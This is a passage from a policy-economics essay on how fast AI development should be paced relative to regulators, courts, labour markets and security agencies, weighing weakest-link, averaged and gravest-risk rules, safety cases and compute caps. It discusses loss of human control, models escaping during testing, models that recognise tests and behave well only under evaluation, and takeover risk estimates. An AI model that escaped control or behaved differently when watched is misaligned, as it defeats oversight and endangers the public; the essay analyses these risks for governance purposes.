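Varian's analysis of liability suggests a partial remedy. Making people pay whenever the system fails does not generally produce the right amount of effort when the outcome depends on the weakest link. A negligence rule can, because only those who fall below a standard of care have to pay. A pacing rule could similarly use the time an institution *should* need, as estimated by outside auditors, instead of the time it takes. An agency then couldn't slow AI by dawdling. But if it missed the standard, the public would still be exposed, so the government would need a way to replace its managers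 or give its work to someone else.

Averaging does not necessarily solve the veto problem. Suppose the licensing boards start taking 33 months per generation instead of 3. Under the weakest-link rule, the first six months of extra delay change nothing because the security agencies are still slower. When the rule averages intervals, every extra month lengthens the permitted interval by a fifth of a month, so the full 30 months double it from 6 months to 12. If the boards stopped work altogether, AI development would stop under either rule.

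Averaging speeds limits this power. If licensing stopped completely, the permitted interval would rise only from 5.2 months to 8. Unfortunately, for the same reason, averaging also lets AI continue almost unchanged when the security agencies close.

### What an average is good for

An average is attractive because it lets a country accept a delay that costs little in one field in exchange for a large gain in another. Suppose the slow sixth body licenses a small profession and its backlog costs the public $1 billion a year, while each new generation of AI brings benefits worth $60 billion. Lengthening the interval between generations from 9 months to 24 would mean 0.83 fewer generations a year, a loss of $50 billion, to save at most $1 billion. These figures are invented, but any rule that ignores the size of the costs can produce a similar result.

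The difficulty with an average is choosing the weights. If licensing gets 60% of the weight and the other four original institutions get 10% each, the average interval is 4.5 months. If the security agencies get the 60% instead, it is 7.5 months. Someone worried about unemployment might give most weight to labor markets, while someone who cares about democratic consent might favor the legislature. The weights could also be based on the severity of the harm each institution prevents. Cornes and Hartley's mathematics takes the weights as given, so it cannot settle which ones to use.

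Weighting institutions by how slow they are avoids having to decide which are important, such as whether courts matter more than licensing boards. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the 1983 paper, described rules that weight contributions by rank, with the smallest counting most. For the five institutions, the slowest might get half the weight, the next a quarter, the third an eighth, and the other two a sixteenth each. Applied to their speeds, these weights give an interval of 6.9 months. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and the security agencies still receive about 1.3 months of work each month.

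A more sensible approach would be to average the harm from overload instead of the institutions' readiness. If T is the interval between generations and tᵢ is the time institution i needs, its overload is

max(0, tᵢ/T − 1).

Overload is zero for an institution with spare capacity, so idle licensing boards cannot make up for overloaded testers. At an interval of 6 months, the security agencies are 50% overloaded, the legislature is 20% overloaded, and the other three are not overloaded. A government could estimate the harm from each overload and compare the total with the benefits of a faster pace.

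People would still disagree about the harm, but they would be arguing about what happens to patients, workers or hospitals, which is easier to investigate than an institution's importance. They would also have to consider how long an overload lasts. A 20% overload creates 2.4 months of unfinished work every year, so even a small one becomes serious if it continues. An average may be reasonable for a temporary backlog that does little damage, but quite wrong for a permanent one.

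### Bottlenecks in output and gaps in protection

Economists who study growth apply the same formula to tasks instead of institutions. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the tasks in an economy as weak links, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 (a ρ of about −2.3). They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a third of GDP, roughly the share they think goes to cognitive work.

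The answer is surprisingly modest. If ρ is negative, an infinite quantity raised to the power ρ is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum and the remaining tasks limit output. If s is the automated share of GDP and σ is the elasticity, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation over time. If it continues its historical pattern across American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only if people have automated the last essential tasks by then.

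Other economists expect bottlenecks to matter less. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to the claim that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast, including bottlenecks in production, and found none of them decisive. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) describe a newer model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. It would therefore be risky to assume that bottlenecks will slow the economy enough to give institutions the time they need.

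Even if Jones and Tonetti are right, the bottlenecks they describe delay benefits, as the FDA's queue of new drugs does. A task that limits output holds back the rest of the economy, but AI developers can keep going when a security agency is overloaded. The faster AI improves, the further protection falls behind.

The same AI can therefore be disappointing for growth and still very dangerous. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks", because damaging one link can do so much harm. An AI that was superhuman at programming but could not run a kindergarten or rewire a house might add little to GDP, but somebody could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

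Some institutions benefit from output bottlenecks. If employers still need people for the tasks that AI cannot do, workers may keep their jobs for longer and labor markets have more time to adjust. Security agencies get much less relief, since hackers don't have to wait for AI to learn the rest of the economy's work. The elasticity of 0.3 allows a little substitution between tasks, which adds a little output in a growth model. It would therefore be a mistake to use it in a pacing rule, where substitution would mean more untested models. With equal weights, the interval would be 6.4 months and the security agencies would receive about 1.4 months of work each month.

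Arguments for slowing AI sometimes treat the two kinds of bottleneck as one. Nardo (2023), in *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit*, a forum post published three weeks after GPT-4's release, argued that AI should slow down because an economy can adapt to new technology only up to a certain rate, and going faster brings no benefit and creates serious risks. Nardo estimated that society needed 5 to 10 years to adapt to the original ChatGPT, but GPT-4 had arrived within months. The estimate was based on the length of slow processes, including 3 to 6 years at university, 5 to 10 years between changes of job and 2 to 10 years for large government projects. Nardo proposed limiting the growth of training runs to 58% a year, or tenfold every five years.

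The claim that faster AI brings no benefit is about output. If it were true, slowing AI would sacrifice little output, but there would still be no reason to slow it unless speed also caused harm. Nardo's list of harms includes unemployment, fraud and human extinction, and different institutions guard against each. The time students spend at university is some evidence of how fast workers can retrain, but very little evidence of how fast a testing institute can find a dangerous model.

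Nardo's argument depends on a high load as well as a lag of 5 to 10 years. One reader objected that companies would not need a separate adjustment for every model, because they could skip older models and adopt the latest, as some developing countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. If one adjustment of 5 to 10 years covers ten generations of AI, society can cope with a new generation every 6 to 12 months.

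*We Should Slow Down*, a blog post from August 2026, supports pacing because rapid change could strain an already fragile social infrastructure. That may well be right, but "social infrastructure" includes some institutions that could cope with a much faster pace and others that are already behind.

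## Should the pace follow the institution that guards against the gravest risk?

The case for the gravest-risk rule is that some harms cannot be undone. People who die in an epidemic cannot be brought back, and people who have permanently lost control of AI systems cannot pass a law to regain it. The rule lets the other institutions catch up later because the harms they deal with can often be repaired. A worker who loses a job to AI may find another, and a legislature that passes a bad law can amend it.

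In the worked example, the security agencies guard against the gravest harm and also need the most time, so the gravest-risk rule permits the same pace as the weakest-link rule, one generation every 9 months. But a slow standards committee could hold everyone back under the weakest-link rule without changing the interval under the gravest-risk rule. The two rules would also give different answers if the agencies improved and needed only 3 months per generation. The gravest-risk rule would then allow a new generation every 3 months, and the legislature would receive 2.4 months of work each month.

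### Weighing harms by severity

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of causing a wave of unemployment with a loss of 100, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100,000. The expected losses are 50 and 1,000, so the catastrophe accounts for about 95% of the total. If a government averaged the paces that different institutions favor, weighting each institution by the expected loss it guards against, the result would mostly follow the one that guards against catastrophe.

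Giving that institution absolute priority is a stricter policy. Suppose a faster pace would cut the chance of the unemployment wave from 50% to 40% but raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 1.005%. The expected loss from unemployment would fall by 10, and the expected loss from catastrophe would rise by 5. Someone who weighs expected losses would accept this trade, but giving catastrophe absolute priority rules it out, however many jobs it would save.

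In a November 2026 essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to giving the gravest risk absolute priority. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But that doesn't settle what to do about a small chance of losing control. Amodei points out that nobody can reduce risks to exactly zero, so a ban on any risk would forbid every new model.

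A usable version of the rule therefore has to specify how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

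The 95% weight can also mislead, because the case for slowing AI depends on how much a slower pace would reduce each harm. If slowing AI halved the chance of the unemployment wave but cut the chance of catastrophe only from 1% to 0.99%, it would reduce the expected harm from unemployment by 25 and from catastrophe by 10.

### Why irreversible harm favors waiting

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study irreversible harm in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive, but nobody knows at first whether it will lead to a disaster. Each year without one is some evidence that the technology is safe. If a disaster happens, some industries that adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it, so the damage continues.

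The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up as evidence of safety accumulates. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technological progress can justify slower adoption, because being unable to reverse adoption could then do more harm.

An example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose an AI system would bring a hospital benefits worth 10 a year but has a 5% chance of a hidden fault, which other hospitals would discover within a year. If the hospital waits that year, it gives up benefits of about 10. If it can remove the system after a fault appears, and the fault does harm equivalent to 20, adopting now carries an expected loss of only 1. If it cannot remove the system and the fault does harm equivalent to 1,000, the expected loss is 50. So even though the chance of a fault is the same,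 the hospital should adopt now in the first case and wait in the second.

Waiting helps a hospital here because somebody else finds the fault. If every hospital waited, they might all learn very little. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider the use of a technology, whereas an AI system could escape while its developer was still testing it. Analyzing that danger requires a model of how AI is developed.

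### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

The fullest model is in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan considers one catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In the model, safety research at AI companies guards against this loss, rather than a public agency. A company divides its computing power among serving customers, improving AI's capabilities, and making it safer. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

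The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, if it has not happened yet. Operating a model creates some hazard, because a model in use for longer has more opportunities to act against its developer. Advancing to a stronger model creates more, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. In slightly simplified notation,

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the hazard of operating the current model, v is how fast capability grows, k is the hazard of each unit of new capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

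The formula implies that slowing AI without learning anything makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose operating today's model carries a 1% risk each month and moving to the next one carries a 3% risk in total. If the move takes 3 months, the total risk is about 6%, and if it takes 6 months, about 9%. Extra time helps only if safety research lowers the risk by more than the extra months raise it.

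The regulator in Gan's model promises to keep the hazard under a ceiling, which in the main scenario is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The limit is 12 months because a foreign rival could catch up in about that time.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how fast safety research works. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At this rate, the catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average.) Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months, calculated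 from unrounded figures. This calculation again multiplies load by lag, with each halving counted as one adjustment.

Development takes 18 months at full speed and can be delayed by at most 12 more, which allows up to 30 months for 17.2 months of safety research. The regulator therefore has some room for error. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the necessary work would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

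The 17.2 months are a minimum because they leave no computing power for building better models. Under Gan's proposed policy, the company does only safety research for the first 12 months and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the company needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow that path, instead of half. It uses the rest for safety, and customers get nothing until month 30.

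| Policy | Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's main assumption | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then some of the spare computing power to safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

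At 69%, the policy only just keeps the hazard below the ceiling. The comparison of 8% with 75% slightly understates the benefit, since full speed would be even more dangerous if safety research were that unproductive. The five-year cost also does not show that customers lose all services for the first two years under the 12-month policy and about half under the cheaper one.

Most of the safety comes from the research, because the ceiling alone permits a lot of risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. A regulator who cares about the total risk should limit the total as well as the monthly rate.

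### How much should anyone trust these numbers?

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project. Its researchers judged that AI would pass through this period in 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that a system of safety assessments could cut the chance to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated that, for the pause to cut the chance to 40%, a month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this rate. The results follow from the AI Futures Project's beliefs, so they are not independent evidence for them.

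Other people think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. When Gan reruns the scenario with lower risks, the ceiling falls in proportion, so the company has to do just as much safety research. If the ceiling stayed the same, a full-speed risk of 10% would require only about two halvings instead of 5.8.

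The speed of the takeoff is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, has made AI research around 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, though this figure has been rising. Progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power only if the figure were at least 15%. Gan also tries a takeoff of 36 months, and all but one of the main comparisons keep their direction.

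The productivity of safety research probably matters most, and people who favor pacing disagree about it. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz doubts that careful work and moderate caution would be enough. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. In Gan's scenario, a company that slows down just enough to stay below the ceiling needs 12 months of delay if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Two people who both want safety research to set the pace could therefore disagree by more than three years about how long to delay AI.

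A company could also do more safety research without delaying AI, by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026) considers this option in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. With an early burst of safety research, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. These are large reductions, but someone who considers a 51% chance of losing control unacceptable would still want to slow development.

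Public agencies fit Gan's model only partly. Discovering that an AI model is dangerous does not reduce the hazard until somebody uses the discovery to fix the model or keep it from causing harm. A testing institute that works twice as fast therefore does not necessarily halve the hazard any sooner.

### Should companies have to show that a model is safe?

One way to apply the gravest-risk rule is to require companies to make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. The pace then depends on how fast companies can make their models safe and show that they are safe.

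Amodei supports a version of this. In June 2026 he wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he also considered limiting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Amodei now prefers to block models whose capabilities outrun their safety and security, because this rewards companies for making models safer.

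The AI Futures Project published the opposite view on the day Amodei's November essay appeared. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous, and other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later.

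Amodei's proposal avoids part of this objection, since it covers training as well as release and requires better security. A regulator could also set the thresholds low enough to leave a margin. But there might be little time to act. In Gan's scenario, the hazard passes the ceiling after 13.1 months at full speed. If auditors then needed 97 days, the time between the date METR's October review covered and its publication, they would finish after about 16.3 months. From month 15.9 onwards, starting a pause with only the usual amount of safety research raises the risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and little of the later danger remains to be prevented. A pause that moved capability researchers' computing power to safety would still help until month 16.7. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends with the period studied. If it continued, late pauses would do more good.

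Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. This is partly because the evidence would have to be very strong. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model would try to escape, and they want to reduce that estimate to 1%. They need evidence that is about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Tests that an unsafe model can recognize would provide far weaker evidence, however many the model passed.

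With no agreed standard, the policy's effect depends heavily on what auditors do when they are unsure. If they reject every case that falls short of proof, the policy becomes a ban on stronger models, but if they approve any case without an obvious flaw, it achieves almost nothing. Westover thinks auditors are more likely to be too lenient, because companies and governments will press them to say yes, and that companies would then continue dangerously with official approval. He also warns of favoritism between companies and, as a lesser concern, of pauses so long that a rival builds powerful AI first.

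The pressure would be considerable. Lotz reported that Amodei himself called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An auditor who withheld approval for two months could make a company lose its lead.

Lifland accepts that such decisions will be contentious but still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh public risks against their own profits. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. That might reduce favoritism, but the government would still lack evidence that nobody knows how to collect.

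Lifland and colleagues viewed the idea more favorably in August, calling a risk limit enforced by independent assessors their best guess at the ideal system. Such a limit could, for example, give all companies a reason to switch to AI methods that are safer but ten times less efficient. However, it would need more preparation and would be hard to run well. Westover likewise wants to develop a science of risk assessment. The disagreement is mainly about what to do before that science exists. Westover would start with simpler measures, such as the cap on research computing power in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

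Westover seems right that safety cases should not be the only brake on AI development while auditors cannot tell a safe model from one that only behaves well in tests. Safety cases are more useful for narrower claims that auditors can check, such as a company's claim that it could detect and stop someone stealing its model.

### Which risk is the gravest?

Amodei lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among AI's risks. Others worry more about what governments might do with AI, or do to control it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) supports having the ability to restrain AI when safety requires it. But Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, also worries that international restraint could concentrate power, or unwisely let authoritarian governments get ahead.

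These risks have different guards, and some of them favor a different pace.

| Gravest risk | Who guards against it | Likely effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Alignment researchers and outside evaluators | Slower development |
| An engineered epidemic | Model testers and health agencies | Slower release of dangerous abilities |
| Concentrated power | Legislatures, courts and the press | Slower, unless the restraint itself concentrates power |
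| An authoritarian rival gets ahead | Armed forces and export-control officials | Possibly faster |

The choice can depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely. If the catastrophe in the earlier example has a 0.01% chance instead of 1%, its expected loss falls from 1,000 to 10, and its share of the total falls from 95% to 17%. The unemployment wave would then be the larger concern. Experts whose estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 100 may disagree about which institution should set the pace, even if they agree on how bad each outcome would be.

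A government could cover several grave risks by following the slowest of the institutions that guard against them. If health agencies needed 12 months to prepare for new biological threats from each generation of AI, and security agencies needed 9 months, the interval between generations would be 12 months. This is the weakest-link rule applied to fewer institutions. People would still argue about which ones to include, but a slow standards committee or licensing board would probably not qualify.

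This does not work for the fear of a rival, which limits how long AI can be delayed. Gan's 12-month deadline is such a limit. If safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline, and the government has to choose which danger to accept.

### Can a tiny probability decide everything?

A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion has the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing 100,000. Anyone who wants to stop a technology could therefore describe a worse disaster, give it a tiny probability and claim that it outweighs everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made fun of this reasoning in a 2009 story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the reward is extremely unlikely but too valuable to ignore.

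Ignoring every risk below some threshold would prevent Pascal's mugging, but small risks can add up. A thousand independent risks of 1 in 10,000 give a 9.5% chance that at least one of them happens. A regulator who dismissed them one at a time would miss a serious danger.

An argument for slowing AI to prevent a disaster is easier to judge with evidence of how the disaster would happen and how much a slower pace would reduce its probability. Models have already broken into real companies' systems during tests, so the risk of a severe cyberattack is based on more than speculation. Delay can also have unlikely but terrible consequences, which have to count against slowing AI if tiny probabilities count in favor of it. For instance, a natural pandemic that AI might have helped to stop could arrive while development is on hold.

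The objection is weaker than it seems when applied to loss of control. The estimates Gan cites range from 5% to 75%, and even a 5% chance of permanently losing control is not tiny. These estimates could be badly wrong, since they rest on judgment rather than records of past disasters. But even someone who accepts only the lowest one can justify some delay without assuming an astronomically large loss.

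### When slower harms weaken the guard

If security agencies became fast enough to allow a new generation of AI every 3 months, labor markets would receive twice as much work as they could handle, and courts 1.6 times as much. The faster pace would make the slower harms worse, even though protection against catastrophe had improved.

Those harms could eventually affect the security agencies themselves, because they get their money and legal powers from legislators, who need votes. A government facing mass unemployment might cut the testing budget to pay for benefits, or drop safety rules in the hope that faster growth would create jobs. Voters who had lost their jobs might also have little patience for officials who talked mainly about disasters that had not happened.

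This can matter even to someone who cares only about catastrophe. With the same invented numbers, suppose the unemployment wave had a one-in-five chance of causing a political backlash that weakened the security agencies and doubled the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 2%. The wave itself has a 50% chance, so the chance of the backlash is 10%. A 10% chance of adding 1,000 to the expected loss adds 100 on average, twice the direct expected loss from unemployment.

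Voters' reactions are hard to predict. David Autor and colleagues found that American districts more exposed to Chinese imports became more politically polarised after the China shock, which suggests that a slow economic harm can change who writes the laws. But discontent about AI could also strengthen regulation. Parekh notes that several candidates for governor won in November 2026 after campaigning for tougher rules on data centers. Such rules may do little to help detect a dangerous model, but the same voters might also support stricter testing.

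A government that gives the gravest risk priority still has reason to watch unemployment, court backlogs and public trust. It should respond to problems in these areas before they threaten the budgets or legal powers of the agencies that guard against that risk, since rebuilding a testing institute after a political backlash could take years. It can sometimes do this without slowing AI. If income support would keep displaced workers from turning against the agencies, the government could pay for it and let the institution that guards against catastrophe continue to set the pace.

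## Can a slow institution be relieved without slowing AI?

When an institution falls behind AI, a government can restrict how people use AI in one field or make the institution faster, instead of slowing AI development. These alternatives matter because most proposals for slowing AI would gain weeks or months, while many institutions need years.

### How much time would the proposals buy?

The AI Futures Project has projected how much delay several proposals would cause. Lifland covers Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run and the waiting periods before a company may use a new model for AI research. Larsen and Dean cover a rule that would let companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable.

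| Measure | What it delays | Projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
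| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities | The rapid acceleration that follows automated AI research | About a year |

These are model projections, and Lifland warns that the ranges around the medians are wide. The figures for the longer wait are also generous, because they assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. The six-week training delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

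The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks at most.

A rough calculation supports the estimate of a year for the cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities before the cap, so a 15% limit cuts that amount by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the cap would keep its capability researchers a little over 12 months behind the computing power they would otherwise have.

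A permanent slowdown in the growth of computing power could achieve more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving that growth also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. An ability that was 12 months away would then arrive in 24. But the model rules out an explosion in AI capabilities driven by better software alone, which many people who favor pacing fear.

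A delay only has to cover the time by which an institution would otherwise be late, not its whole lag. Two months is slightly longer than organisations took to patch half of the critical vulnerabilities under attack. A year would be enough for AISI to build two new test ranges, one after the other, or for California to pass another law like SB 53 and put it into force. But a year is less than a fifth of the 63 months between the proposal of the EU AI Act and the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. Labor markets would gain the least. If workers moved at the rate they left routine jobs in Lehr and Restrepo's work, only about 1% of those affected would move during a five-month delay.

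A single delay also does less than a permanently slower pace. In the worked example, a new generation every 6 months gives the security agencies 1.5 months of work each month. If development stopped for a year, they could clear 12 months of work, but that much would build up again within two years after development resumed. If they instead cut the time they need for each generation from 9 months to 6, the backlog would stop growing.

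According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes. That would give many slow institutions time to adjust, but the plan depends on an international agreement. Larsen and Dean think the year their own cap would provide is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

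### Several targets need several instruments

The economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. For example, a central bank that can only change its interest rate usually cannot hit both a chosen inflation rate and a chosen exchange rate, because it would have to solve two equations with one unknown.

A pacing rule is slightly different because it sets ceilings rather than exact targets. A pace slow enough for the slowest institution is slow enough for all of them, so one instrument can work. But protecting people from a few uses of AI this way delays all the others too.

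A single instrument can also relieve one institution and burden another. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, moving computing power away from capabilities raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Evaluators would have more time before the next generation of AI, but employers could run nearly three times as much AI in the meantime. A government that also wanted to protect workers would need a second instrument.

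*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes different instruments for different harms. A hard cap on research computing power would guard against dangers that might appear suddenly, such as misaligned AI or catastrophic misuse. Below the cap, a tax that rises with computing power would address harms that grow gradually. A separate tax on the use of AI systems above some level of capability would aim to limit mass unemployment. This last tax is closest to the automation taxes in the labor-market models because it applies to the use that displaces workers.

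The table applies the same idea to the five institutions.

| Institution | What could relieve it while development continues | When this would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Professional licensing | Restricting particular uses, such as unsupervised prescribing | Developers cannot reliably block the use |
| Labor markets | A tax on automation, or income support | AI takes over new occupations before workers can retrain for them |
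| Courts | Keeping the right to sue, and requiring records and insurance | The harm exceeds what any company can pay |
| Legislatures | Delegating details to an agency | The agency has no power over a danger that needs a quick response |
| Security agencies | Delaying release while defenders prepare | The danger arises during training or internal use |

The case for not slowing AI development is clearest in professional licensing and labor markets, where the harm comes from how people use AI. Courts and legislatures mostly need existing companies to follow clear rules, which companies can do without developing fewer new models.

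Security agencies are different because part of the danger arises inside the developer, and delaying release does little to reduce that part. Better security at the developer can help stop models from escaping during tests and foreign governments from stealing them. If that security is not good enough, the remaining option is to train or use the model later.

Amodei's waiting period is hard to classify as a limit on either use or development, because the use it restricts is AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on computing power for research about as good as such a wait, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the wait does more in the long run.

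### Making the institution faster

Legislatures can act in advance by giving an agency standing powers. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure AI capabilities, partly with private benchmarks that companies cannot easily game, and use the results to adjust how much computing power companies must devote to customers and safety. Congress would not have to vote on each adjustment. In the worked example, if delegation cut the share of generations that need a new statute from one in five to one in twenty, the legislature's time per generation would fall from 7.2 months to 1.8.

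Companies could also do some of the preparation before any law requires it. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each one by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish totals checked by an independent auditor. Larsen and Dean admit that the line between capabilities work and other work is hard to define. But they argue that if companies had already tested the process, legislators could write a law faster and regulators could enforce it more easily.

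Hiring helps most when people can work in parallel, as test builders can, and much less when the delay comes from disagreement. Suppose a legislature has a 36-month lag, with a third spent on drafting and analysis and the rest on negotiation and votes. Even if new staff or AI cut the time for drafting and analysis to zero, the lag would still be 24 months.

AI could also do some of an agency's work. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, describes bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and argues that AI could improve all these functions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel argues that this would make government busier but not necessarily better, because officials' incentives may limit an agency more than its ability to process information does.

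Broughel's main example is the public comment process. American agencies have to invite comments on proposed regulations, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important one. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take money and expertise to write, so it was a sign that the sender had a stake and something to say.

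AI removes that signal by making expert-sounding comments almost effortless to write. Fake comments were a problem even before generative AI: New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality were fabricated. If agencies respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge will have less reason to comment.

AI can increase both an agency's speed and its workload. If AI lets officials read comments five times as fast but brings in ten times as many, reading them all takes twice as long as before.

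Broughel also doubts that an AI-written explanation would show how officials really decided. An agency could choose a policy for political reasons, then have AI write a persuasive justification. In a reply, Caputo calls this "scrutability theater" and accepts that it could happen and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check the agencies' work, which might give officials a reason to use AI well.

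Broughel's objection seems strongest where results are hard to check. Confirming that a hack succeeded is much easier than judging whether a 500-page regulation is wise. So AI is more likely to relieve testing institutes than legislatures, although a testing institute also needs an incentive to report bad news.

More capable agencies could be dangerous in other ways. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) worry that advanced AI could produce an overbearing state that watches and controls its citizens, or a state that loses its legitimacy because private groups use AI better than it does. A government that refuses to use AI therefore also takes a risk. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), reject the idea that general AI will lead to a bureaucracy without people.

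### Why the limit has to be revisable

When the slowest institution speeds up, another becomes the binding constraint, as the legislature did in the worked example once the security agencies became faster. A law that still fixed the interval at 9 months would then delay AI for no benefit. The interval may also need to be longer. If the next generation of AI brought a new biological danger and doubled the security agencies' load, they would need 18 months.

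The timing of the danger is also uncertain. The Substack version of *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause could come too early, when the extra time is less useful and people are learning less about when the critical period will be. It argues that caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes the government can change, would be better.

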